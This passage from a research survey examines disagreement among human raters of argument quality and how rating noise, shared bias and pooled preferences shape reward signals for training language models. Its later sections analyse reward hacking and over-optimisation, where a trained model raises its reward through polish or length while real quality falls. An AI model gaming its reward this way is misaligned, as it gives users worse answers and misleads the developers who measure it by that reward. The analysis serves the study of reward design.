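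The published alphas are 0.32 among liberals, 0.29 among conservatives and 0.16 for everyone together, which suggests that readers agree mainly with their own side, but these alphas are hard to reconcile with the study's raw figures. On the simpler question of whether an editorial had any effect at all, the three liberals all gave the same answer 48% of the time. Given how often liberals chose each answer, chance alone would produce about 46%. That implies an alpha of about 0.04, but the published alpha is 0.30. The counts still show a difference between the two sides' answers, but there is less reason to think that members of each side agree with one another.

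Some disagreement also comes from the question itself. If an editorial reinforces a liberal's view and challenges a conservative's, the two readers give it different labels even if both think it is well argued.

In a follow-up, *Analyzing the Persuasive Effect of Style in News Editorial Argumentation*, El Baff, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2020) trained programs to predict an editorial's effect on liberal and conservative readers. For liberals, F1 was 0.36 using content alone and 0.43 using content and style. For conservatives, no combination of features did significantly better than guessing. The researchers infer that style matters when the reader shares the newspaper's ideology. But the conservative raters' labels may simply have been noisier, and repeating the study with a conservative newspaper would help test that.

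### Social groups and guidelines

Point of view and ambiguity can also interact, because a vague guideline leaves more room for a rater's background to affect the label. Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues tested this in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining* (2022) with 1,013 American raters in four groups: liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men. Each rater received about ten sentences on cloning or the minimum wage and one of four guidelines adapted or reconstructed from earlier argument-mining studies. Raters judged whether each sentence contained a claim or argument, not how good it was.

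Under the loosest guideline, which asked only for an opinionated claim, the groups marked similar shares of the sentences. Under the three stricter guidelines, the shares differed significantly by both politics and gender, and conservative men tended to mark the most. Agreement between groups was also low under the loosest guideline, so similar shares didn't mean that the groups marked the same sentences.

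Agreement between men and women, or between liberals and conservatives, reached a kappa of only about 0.2. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues take the low agreement as a sign that the groups interpret the guidelines differently. But under each guideline, only one person from each group rated each sentence, so the study cannot show whether two liberal women would have agreed more than a liberal woman and a conservative man. The differences in how many sentences each group marked are better evidence of a group effect.

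Ratings that reflect the rater's beliefs can still be wrong. Someone who supports the death penalty may underrate arguments against it, which is bias if the question is whether the premises support the claim. *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025) cites Stanovich and West (1997), who found that more open-minded thinkers evaluated arguments more accurately regardless of their prior beliefs. If some people evaluate arguments more accurately than others, some of the disagreement between raters is error, even if they are all sincere.

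### Predicting which arguments will divide raters

A program can try to predict whether people will disagree, rather than what a particular person will think. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, did this for the values behind arguments. One argument in their data favours a multi-party political system because it would bring in fresh ideas. One rater might connect this argument with equal opportunity for everyone, and another with achievement and personal security.

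The researchers used four raters' labels for eight common values. Their first method predicted each rater's labels separately and then looked for differences. Its F1 was at most 0.36, worse than the 0.51 from random guessing. A program trained directly on whether the raters had disagreed had an F1 of up to 0.80.

Disagreement therefore follows some pattern that a program can learn from the text. But the study counts an argument as subjective if even one rater's labels differ from the others', so a rater's mistake counts as much as a difference in values. The program can flag arguments that need more raters, but it can't explain why they will disagree. It also predicts which value an argument appeals to, not whether the argument is good.

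### Asking the same rater again

The most direct test for slips is to have people rate the same arguments twice, far enough apart that they have forgotten their first scores. Suppose A's two sets of scores correlate at $r_{AA}$, B's two sets at $r_{BB}$, and A's scores with B's at $r_{AB}$. If slips are random, the correlation between A and B without any slips would be

$$\rho=\frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}}$$

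If A's and B's ratings correlate at 0.4 with each other and at only 0.5 with their own repeat ratings, then $\rho$ is 0.8, so slips explain most of their disagreement. If the correlation with their own repeat ratings is 0.9, $\rho$ is 0.44, and most of the disagreement is stable. Stable disagreement could still come from ambiguity, since a rater who misunderstands a guideline will probably misunderstand it again.

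It would help most to test whether raters agree with their own earlier judgments, but research on argument quality largely lacks such tests. The Dagstuhl and GAQCorpus studies measured how far raters agreed with one another, but not with themselves. Results from other tasks are a poor substitute. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single expert analysed the grammar of medieval Latin documents and met the same phrases again weeks or months later. The two analyses matched more than 99% of the time. The expert regards this as an upper limit because repeated formulas are the easiest text to label consistently. Deciding whether a premise is sufficient is also much less mechanical than labelling grammar.

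*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares the labels raters gave the same texts before and after a long job identifying techniques of social influence. This design does not separate inconsistency from learning, because a rater who changes a label after weeks of practice may have been careless the first time or may have become better at the task.

### Letting raters review and discuss

*VariErr NLI* (2024) concludes that what looks like legitimate variation between raters often conceals errors. Four raters judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. They later reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own. Raters missed some of their own errors in this review. Of 153 "neutral" labels that failed it, 92 failed only because the other raters rejected them.

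Those 92 labels are the difficult cases. The raters who gave them stood by them, so they were not slips in the sense used here. The other three raters either spotted an error of judgment or outvoted a reasonable minority view.

Discussion has the same problem. Lindahl reports that when only one rater had marked a passage as argumentative, the others often agreed once they discussed it. Lindahl suggests that the raters had been focusing on different things in the text. The others may also have overlooked the passage by mistake, or deferred to a colleague who had thought about it more. Asking each rater privately after the discussion would help to rule out deference.

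### Looking for stable camps

If disagreement comes from points of view, the same raters should consistently agree with each other. For *ARGUS* (2026), seven students judged whether online comments contained stories, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.40. The researchers grouped the students by how often they agreed with one another and found two distinct groups. *ARGUS* concludes that the disagreement reflects stable differences in perspective rather than random error.

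That conclusion needs more support, because grouping methods can find clusters even in random data. A better test would be to form the groups on one set of comments and check whether they hold on another. Stable groups could also result from raters reading the guideline in two ways. If the groups disappear once someone clarifies what counts as a story, the cause was ambiguity.

### Rewriting the guideline

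The best direct evidence on argument quality comes from rewriting the instructions. After 13 pilot studies, Lauscher and colleagues replaced the taxonomy's detailed scores with guiding questions and asked for only four scores. They tried the new guideline and interface on 200 arguments from the Dagstuhl corpus, with ten crowd workers per argument. They then used it for GAQCorpus, which covers three kinds of text. The table gives the alpha between the crowd's mean score and the experts' score:

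| | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dagstuhl, earlier crowd study | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Dagstuhl, new guideline | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| GAQCorpus, question-and-answer posts | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| GAQCorpus, debate posts | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| GAQCorpus, restaurant reviews | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Agreement on the Dagstuhl arguments rose on every dimension, so unclear instructions probably caused part of the earlier disagreement. The two studies also used different interfaces and probably different workers, so the guideline may not explain the whole increase. The ratings were also averaged over ten people, and agreement between individual crowd workers was low.

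With the same guideline, alpha was also much lower for debate posts than for question-and-answer posts. Raters' own views may matter more on contested topics. Alternatively, the debate posts may have been similar in quality, which would lower alpha regardless of the raters' views.

### Perspectivism and the case against it

Perspectivists think researchers should stop treating disagreement as a defect. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies the views cannot all be right. Weak perspectivism keeps each rater's labels in the data. Strong perspectivism also builds the different views into the model and its evaluation.

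They mainly argue that a majority vote deletes valid minority views, which nobody can recover from the published label. The result may also unintentionally favour one group. When Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues compared their raters' labels with the original labels for the same sentences, liberals matched best under three of the four guidelines. The researchers infer that the original raters were probably liberal. Anyone who used those labels as ground truth would have adopted a mostly liberal reading of what counts as an argument.

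Teruel and colleagues, by contrast, treat low agreement as a symptom of a badly defined concept, and they redefine the concept until agreement improves. For example, they merged "major claims" with ordinary claims. A program trained on the unmerged labels could not recognise major claims at all. On this view, keeping everyone's labels preserves the confusion, and other researchers won't be able to reproduce the results.

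Plank's case assumes that raters usually give their best judgment, but 65% of the disagreements in the *Question Time* study were errors. Teruel and colleagues can raise agreement by dropping the question that divided people, but this is an improvement only if the question didn't matter. Romberg and colleagues, who favour perspectivism, accept that separating errors from valid differences would also improve ordinary averaged labels.

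Keeping individual labels takes little effort and lets researchers run these tests later, so the case for weak perspectivism is compelling. Strong perspectivism needs evidence that the differences between raters are valid, and that evidence varies by dimension.

The case for point of view as the source of disagreement is strongest for *effectiveness*. An argument is effective if it persuades its audience, so two audiences can disagree without either being wrong. The studies of belief, personality and politics all measured persuasion or something close to it. The new guideline also raised agreement least on effectiveness, though agreement there started higher than on cogency or reasonableness.

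The evidence supports the critics on *reasonableness*, where alpha rose from 0.13 to 0.48, the largest gain of any dimension. This suggests that the earlier crowd workers had not understood what they were supposed to rate.

Disagreement about *cogency* is harder to classify. Its alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.46, so part of the disagreement again came from the instructions. The studies of persuasion do not show that people's cogency ratings follow their beliefs, and if the ratings do, the cause could be bias. Still, a cogent argument needs acceptable premises, and what a rater finds acceptable depends partly on what they already believe.

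## What makes a reward signal stable

A developer who wants to use ratings of arguments as a reward does not need raters to agree about everything. The number that goes into training does have to be stable, and it can be stable in four different ways:

- *Repeatability*: a rater who scores the same text again gives it the same score.
- *Agreement*: different raters give the same text similar scores.
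- *Transfer*: the average score stays about the same when the raters come from a different population.
- *Robustness to training*: the score still tracks quality after training has pushed a model to raise it.

Studies of argument quality mostly report agreement. Training needs robustness, which a signal can lack even when it has the other three.

### How each kind of stability can fail

Raters can be perfectly repeatable without agreeing with each other. Rater A could give the death-penalty argument a 3 every month for a year while Rater B gives it a 1 every time. AI raters come close to this. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI models each score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times. Nine models needed only one run to give a reproducible score, and the other three needed two. But the average scores of the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on a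 scale of 0 to 1,000.

People are less consistent when they repeat a judgment. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), raters scored images again after five months. Their old and new scores correlated at 0.788, compared with about 0.67 between different raters. The previous section's correction for slips raises the correlation between raters to 0.67/0.788 ≈ 0.85, so a little over half of their apparent disagreement came from individual raters' inconsistency. Repeatability also depends on the question. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments twice, months apart, and chose much the same boundaries but different labels.

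Raters can agree with each other and still change their own scores. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, higher than either rater's correlation with their own earlier scores. The two had probably moved towards a common standard, and they might have moved again in a third round.

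Agreement within a group of raters is weak evidence that another group would give similar scores. In pilot studies for *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment*, linguists agreed with one another on overall quality about as well for debate posts (an alpha of 0.33) as for question-and-answer posts (0.29). But the crowd's average scores matched the linguists' much less well on debate posts, as the previous section showed.

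A reward signal that transfers between groups of raters isn't necessarily robust either. If experts, students and crowd workers all score longer arguments slightly too high, a model trained on any group's scores can still learn to pad its arguments.

### The parts of a rating

Splitting a rating into parts shows which of these failures averaging can cure. The score that rater $i$ gives argument $a$ is

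$$x_{ia}=q_a+s_i+p_{ia}+e_{ia}+c_a$$

The table explains each part, with invented numbers for the death-penalty argument:

| Part | Rater A | Rater B | With more raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q_a$: true quality | 1.8 | 1.8 | Stays |
| $s_i$: the rater's leniency (+) or severity (−) towards all arguments | +0.3 | −0.3 | Averages out |
| $p_{ia}$: the rater's preference for or against this argument | +0.6 | −0.6 | Averages out |
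| $e_{ia}$: random error | +0.1 | −0.1 | Averages out |
| $c_a$: error that all raters share | +0.2 | +0.2 | Stays |
| Rating | 3.0 | 1.0 | |

The mean rating is 2.0, which is 0.2 too high, perhaps because clear prose impresses both raters. Adding a thousand raters with the same bias would not reduce this error.

Suppose that $n$ raters, drawn at random from one population, each score the argument $m$ times, and that the individual parts are independent and average zero in that population. The expected squared error of their mean is then

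$$\frac{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_p^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}+c_a^2$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one part. Asking the same people again raises $m$, which reduces only random error. Adding people raises $n$, which reduces everything except the shared error. Severity also stops mattering if the same panel scores every argument, or if raters only choose between two arguments, because it then affects both sides equally.

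$q_a$ is fixed in advance when a question has a ground truth, but for the death-penalty argument the developer has to choose a standard. If the developer defines quality as the average verdict of some population, the shared error is zero by definition, and that population's taste for clear prose becomes part of quality. The assumption that preferences average zero also holds for only one population at a time. The average may be different in another population, and a larger sample from the original one won't reveal the difference.

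### Measuring the parts

Researchers in educational testing estimate most of these parts with generalizability theory. They have several raters score the same texts, preferably more than once, and work out how much of the variance comes from the texts, the raters, the combination of rater and text, and repetition. They can then predict how reliable the scores would be with a different number of raters or repetitions.

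In Sunkavalli's data, differences between essays (including the questions they answered) account for 60% of the variance, and differences in how severely the models score account for 17%. Another 15% comes from models scoring different essays or questions relatively higher. Repeated runs account for the remaining 8%, so repeating them can reduce only the smallest part. Raters can also differ little and still be unreliable, because raters who give nearly every text the same score hardly separate good from bad. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) reports that AI raters varied less than human raters but were less reliable, at 0.71 compared with 0.81 for two raters and two writing tasks.

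The method's main weakness is that it cannot separate quality from shared error. Both raise every rater's score for the same texts, so both count as signal. Sunkavalli's variance figures imply that the mean of all 12 models would rank essays with a reliability of about 0.98. But each model's scores correlated with human scores at only 0.47 to 0.56, and averaging all 12 would raise that to just under 0.6 if the models are about equally variable. Some of the remaining gap must be error in the human scores, which came from websites that mark practice essays. The rest comes from something the models share with one another but not with the human markers.

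*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates the problem with simulated data, in which the true sources of variation are known. Repeated runs of one AI model with one prompt had an alpha of about 0.93. Reliability fell to 0.74 when differences between models and between equivalent prompts counted as error. Averaging five runs of the same setup raised it only to 0.78, but averaging four runs spread over two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88.

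Kishore had also built a bias into the AI scores, which rose with the length of the text while the human scores did not. The bias was not visible in any reliability figure, and the averaged AI scores still correlated at 0.88 with the human mean. It appeared only when Kishore checked whether the gap between AI and human scores grew with length. A developer therefore has to suspect a particular shared error before testing for it.

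Kishore's example also shows that a developer can raise reliability by making a narrower claim. With four prompts and three models, reliability was 0.93 for predicting what other capable models would say, but 0.98 if those three models were the only raters that mattered. The higher figure is legitimate, but it applies only to that panel and doesn't show that other models would agree.

### How many raters a reliable mean needs

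If one rater has reliability $\rho$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of $n$ raters:

$$\rho_n=\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

On the Dagstuhl arguments, Romberg and colleagues found an alpha for overall quality of 0.14 among crowd workers and 0.443 among experts. Treating alpha as the reliability of a single rater, a mean with reliability 0.8 needs

$$n=\frac{0.8\times(1-0.14)}{0.14\times(1-0.8)}\approx24.6$$

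crowd workers, or 25 in practice. The same calculation gives 5.03 experts, so five fall just short and six are enough.

Alpha only approximates single-rater reliability. The formula also assumes that the raters are interchangeable, with independent errors of similar size. Above all, it counts whatever the raters share as signal. If the average ratings from 25 people have a reliability of 0.8, averages from another 25 people in the same crowd would correlate with them at about 0.8, but experts might still disagree with both sets.

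From the published figures, the formula predicts a reliability of 0.62 for the mean of ten crowd workers and 0.70 for the mean of three experts. If the two groups applied the same standard, their means should correlate at about √(0.62 × 0.70) ≈ 0.66. Wachsmuth and colleagues found an alpha of 0.43 between them. Differences in leniency and spread also lower alpha, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap suggests that the groups were partly measuring different things. Hiring more crowd workers would make the crowd's average more precise but wouldn't remove the part of the gap caused by that difference.

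### What random error costs

Developers can use ratings without training a model on them by generating several outputs and keeping the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-$n$ sampling. This is a simple way to see how unreliable ratings make results worse.

Suppose a model writes 16 arguments whose quality varies normally, and the ratings add independent, normally distributed error. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the ratings have reliability $\rho$, the expected quality of the selected argument, in standard deviations of quality above average, is

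$$1.77\times\sqrt{\rho}$$

Perfect ratings would yield the full gain of 1.77 standard deviations. The panel of 25, with a reliability of 0.8, yields 1.58, and a single crowd worker, with a reliability of 0.14, yields 0.66. The single worker's choice is still better than a random one, but the winning argument looks 4.7 standard deviations better than average, and only 14% of that is real. To match the panel by generating more arguments instead of adding raters, a developer would need one crowd worker to rate roughly 50,000 of them.

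Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the general rule behind this result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of reward raises expected quality by $\rho$ points. Because $\rho$ is small for unreliable ratings but never negative, random error of this kind slows learning without reversing it.

In a similar test, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*) used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its choices, then added random noise that reversed 33.6% of those choices. The best quality they could reach still rose with the number of comparisons along the same type of curve, although the fit was slightly looser. Because the noise was independent from one comparison to the next, the experiment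 does not test errors that raters share.

Even independent error can reverse learning if it is occasionally very large. Suppose one output in 1,000 contains a string that adds 10 points to its reward regardless of quality, while quality has a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the highest-reward output from 100 gives an expected quality of about 2.3. Choosing from 1,000 gives only about 1.4, because the winner then usually contains the string.

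Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the effect of selecting for ever higher reward depends on how the reward's error is distributed. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, quality can end up no better than average, because there is always a larger error to find. If the error is light-tailed, as normally distributed error is, and also independent of quality, expected quality keeps rising. Scores from the two openly available reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, but they doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

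Averaging limits the effect of one rater's extreme error, since a 10-point mistake by one of 25 people shifts the mean by only 0.4 points. It doesn't correct an error made by a single reward model that scores every output.

### When the mix of raters changes

Suppose an argument's style divides raters. Supporters reward it with +1 and opponents with −1. If 60% of raters are supporters, the mean reward is

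$$0.60\times1-0.40\times1=+0.20$$

and training makes the style more common. If the next group of raters contains 45% supporters, the mean is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, and training suppresses the same style. No rater has changed their mind. With 10,000 raters from the original population, the mean would be +0.20 with a standard error of about 0.01, so the developer would have a very precise estimate of a number that holds only for that population.

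In the example, both sides feel equally strongly. If opponents gave −2 instead, the mean would be negative with 60% supporters and positive only if supporters made up more than two thirds. The sign of the mean therefore depends on how people use the scale as well as how many are on each side.

A developer who knows which side each rater is on can make the reward signal stable by fixing each side's weight, so that recruiting more opponents no longer changes the reward. But someone has to choose the weights, and equal weights would give this style a reward of zero. The developer also has to know which differences between raters matter, and most argument-quality datasets record little about their raters.

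Changing the AI rater can have a similar effect. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6, the average essay score fell by 133 points out of 1,000. A uniform fall would not affect comparisons between two essays, but a change in which essays the model prefers would.

### Rewarding polish

The other failure that more raters cannot cure occurs even if the population never changes. Suppose every rater's score equals quality plus 0.6 times polish, where polish is fluent, confident writing that adds nothing to the quality the developer wants. One unit of effort buys either one unit of quality or two units of polish. "Effort" here stands for anything limited that training can redirect, such as computation or space in the answer. With ten units to spend:

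| Effort on quality | Effort on polish | Quality | Polish | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 11 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 12 |

Each unit of effort adds 1.0 to the reward if it goes to quality and 1.2 if it goes to polish, so training that maximises the reward puts all effort into polish. A model that began by splitting ten units evenly would raise its reward from 11 to 12 while its quality fell from 5 to 0.

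The raters could look excellent before training. If quality and polish varied independently and equally across the original model's outputs, reward and quality would correlate at 1/√1.36 ≈ 0.86. Picking the highest-reward output of 16 would give an expected quality 1.51 standard deviations above average, because selection can only choose among outputs the original model already writes. Training can change what the model writes, so a high correlation measured beforehand is weak evidence about the quality of the trained model's outputs.

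The all-or-nothing result depends on constant returns. If both kinds of effort have diminishing returns, so that $e$ units produce $\sqrt{e}$ of quality or $2\sqrt{e}$ of polish, the split that maximizes reward puts 59% of effort into polish and 41% into quality. Quality then reaches 64% of its maximum. With constant returns, a weight on polish below 0.5 would send all effort to quality, so the relative effort each requires matters as much as the raters' bias.

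Economists have long studied this problem in employment. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) uses the term "window dressing" for effort that raises a rating without raising value. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) cites Holmström and Milgrom (1991), who argued that a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to tie their pay to test scores, because performance pay draws time away from creative problem-solving. The same reasoning suggests that a developer with a partly wrong reward should sometimes optimize it less strongly.

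Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI training. They prove that if an evaluation leaves out some aspects of quality, an optimised model will put less effort into them than the ideal split requires. The theorem does not show that training makes a model worse. Their model also lets reward drive only a share $\lambda$ of behaviour, while the developer's true objective drives the rest. In the polish example with constant returns, effort moves to polish only if $\lambda$ is above 5/6. A model that has learned to value quality from another part of its training could therefore resist a moderately biased reward.

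### Over-optimising a learned reward

Reward models add their own errors to those of the raters. Gao and colleagues studied these errors by using a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model against the smaller models. Repeatability, agreement and transfer were as good as they could be, because the only rater was a simulated one that was perfectly consistent and never changed.

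The true reward, meaning the large model's own score, still rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued. This is reward over-optimisation. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gain followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected outputs have moved from the model's original ones. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using selections from up to 1,000 outputs, and it went on to predict results for up to 60,000.

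The best-of-16 calculation shows that independent, normally distributed error cannot produce the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem.

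Aouad and colleagues worked out how much gain a given amount of data can support. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2\pi M)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $\pi$ is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Best-of-16 sampling has a $K$ of 1.84, which gives a ceiling of 1.92 standard deviations, slightly above the 1.77 that perfect ratings achieve. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. Once $K$ exceeds the data term, further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling and may exploit the reward model's mistakes.

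Developers can also collect fresh ratings during training and update the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final true reward in reinforcement learning. This works when the raters can see what the reward model got wrong. Raters who overvalue polish will overvalue it in the new outputs too, so the updated reward model will learn the same error. AISI lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of such systematic error. One remedy it proposes to study is pooling several raters' judgments, which would help with the blind spots that differ from person to person.

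## Reward models trained on divided human preferences

When a developer pools many raters' preferences, each output gets a single reward. Nobody can tell from that reward whether the raters were unsure or were confident but disagreed with each other.

### What a 60–40 split becomes

In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two rewards determines the predicted chance that a rater prefers one output to the other. If a share $p$ of the choices between A and B go to A, the best-fitting gap is

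$$r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose A is the death-penalty argument, B is a rival that answers the point about deterrence but has less reliable facts, and 60% of choices go to A. The gap is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. This gap could arise because every rater is torn and picks A six times out of ten, or because 60% of raters always pick A and 40% always pick B. The reward model treats these two populations alike because the formula contains only $p$. Asking the same people again would distinguish them, because torn raters would repeat their first choice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) and committed raters would always repeat it.

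Majority voting widens the gap, so a larger panel makes the question look more settled even though the raters' opinions haven't changed. With three raters from either population, A wins the majority 64.8% of the time and the gap becomes 0.61. With five raters, the gap is 0.77.

Training can widen the gap further. RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model. If the original model writes A and B equally often, the optimal model favours A over B with odds of $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$ to 1. With $\beta=1$ these odds are 1.5 to 1, which reproduces the 60–40 split. With $\beta=0.1$ they are about 58 to 1, so the model writes A 98% of the time. Even if the reward model records the split accurately, the trained model may therefore rarely write B, the answer 40% prefer.

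### Pooled preferences as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but the reward model never receives, such as who the rater is. They prove that if raters compare all pairs equally often and data is unlimited, the Bradley–Terry model ranks outputs by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An output's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all alternatives.

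This can produce odd winners. Suppose 60% of raters rank three arguments X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X:

| | Preferred to X | Preferred to Y | Preferred to Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

Y gets the highest reward, even though most raters prefer X to Y. Y's fitted reward is 0.31 higher than X's, which implies that 58% of raters prefer Y to X, when only 40% do. Without Z in the data, X would have had the highest reward. The weak outputs a developer includes for comparison can therefore determine which of the strong ones training favours.

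Raters also have a reason to lie. If the 60% claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's average would drop to 40% and X would come first.

The count also leaves out how much a choice matters to each rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains slightly, while the poorer students lose a great deal. If 80% of customers are in the majority, the reward gap is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, however much the other 20% lose.

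### How often raters divide, and over what

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual ratings behind two preference datasets that had previously been published only with combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared the two responses in each of about 10,000 pairs and said whether their preference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers derived preferences for about 12,000 pairs from the differences in score.

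A pair counted as divided if raters preferred different responses, unless every preference was slight or a tie. This was true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement between raters, measured by a weighted version of Cohen's kappa that counts larger differences more heavily, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

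To find out why, the researchers read samples of divided pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity: how much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format: lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
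| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Complexity: how much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

One MultiPref prompt was a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. A HelpSteer2 prompt was an instruction to pretend to be a database server. One response described such a server, while the other started acting as one.

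Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste and not from rater error, but the table supports this less strongly than they claim. The "errors" row counts mistakes in the responses, and no row counts mistakes by raters. The categories also describe how two responses differ, which may not be why the raters disagreed. Many pairs that raters agree on presumably also differ in length, and without the same coding for those pairs it is hard to know how much length contributes to disagreement.

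Some choices may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that people will choose when asked, even if they had no view beforehand, and argues that developers should find out how many such choices their data contains before deciding how to combine it. The published agreement figures for both collections can't show this, since they compare raters only with one another.

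### Decisive rewards on divided pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give a large gap to pairs on which raters agree and a small one to pairs that divide them. Zhang and colleagues trained several on Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each collection. One was a regression model, which predicts the 1–5 helpfulness score directly. The researchers also asked an AI judge to compare the responses and recorded how often it named a winner instead of a tie:

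| Kind of pair | Regression model's reward gap (HelpSteer2) | AI judge names a winner (MultiPref) | AI judge names a winner (HelpSteer2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on a winner | 1.57 | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most raters call it a tie | 0.86 | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Raters divided | 1.22 | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Raters strongly divided | 1.34 | 76.0% | 65.0% |

When annotators strongly disagreed about which of two responses was better, the gap between the regression model's scores for them was 85% as large as when annotators agreed. The model was trained on average or majority labels, so its training data didn't show how divided the annotators were.

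Training on every individual label did not enable the Bradley–Terry model to pick out the pairs that divided annotators. On MultiPref, it lowered the model's average confidence in its preferred response from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties. The gap between the two responses' rewards shrank on pairs of every kind. A small gap is also ambiguous, since it may mean either that annotators disagree or that they all consider the responses equal.

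When one MultiPref response complied with a potentially harmful request and the other refused, the AI judge preferred the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. If a developer decided that a model should refuse whenever some users would want a refusal, the model would lose points with this judge for doing so.

### What an average can hide

Two groups of annotators can rank models in the same order while disagreeing on many individual comparisons. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared the majority choices of experts and crowd workers on part of MultiPref. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of comparisons, yet ranked the six language models in the same order. They disagreed about as often when the two models being compared were far apart in quality as when they were close.

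Someone who only wants to rank six models can ignore those reversals, but a reward model learns from the individual comparisons. Some reversals must be due to chance, though, because each pair had only four raters in total, so each group's majority consisted of very few people.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what is lost when a developer keeps only the most popular answer. They collected judgments from twenty Malaysian participants on AI responses to 107 prompts about value-laden topics. Each prompt had three responses, and three participants judged whether each response was acceptable. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses had majority support, so choosing a single winner would discard an answer that most of its raters accepted. The response in position C won only 14 prompts but had majority support in 73.

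Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported answers, close to the observed 79%. The 79% therefore shows that raters were often content with several answers, but it doesn't establish Chua and colleagues' suggestion that the answers appealed to distinct cultural points of view. Participants' written reasons are better evidence for that suggestion.

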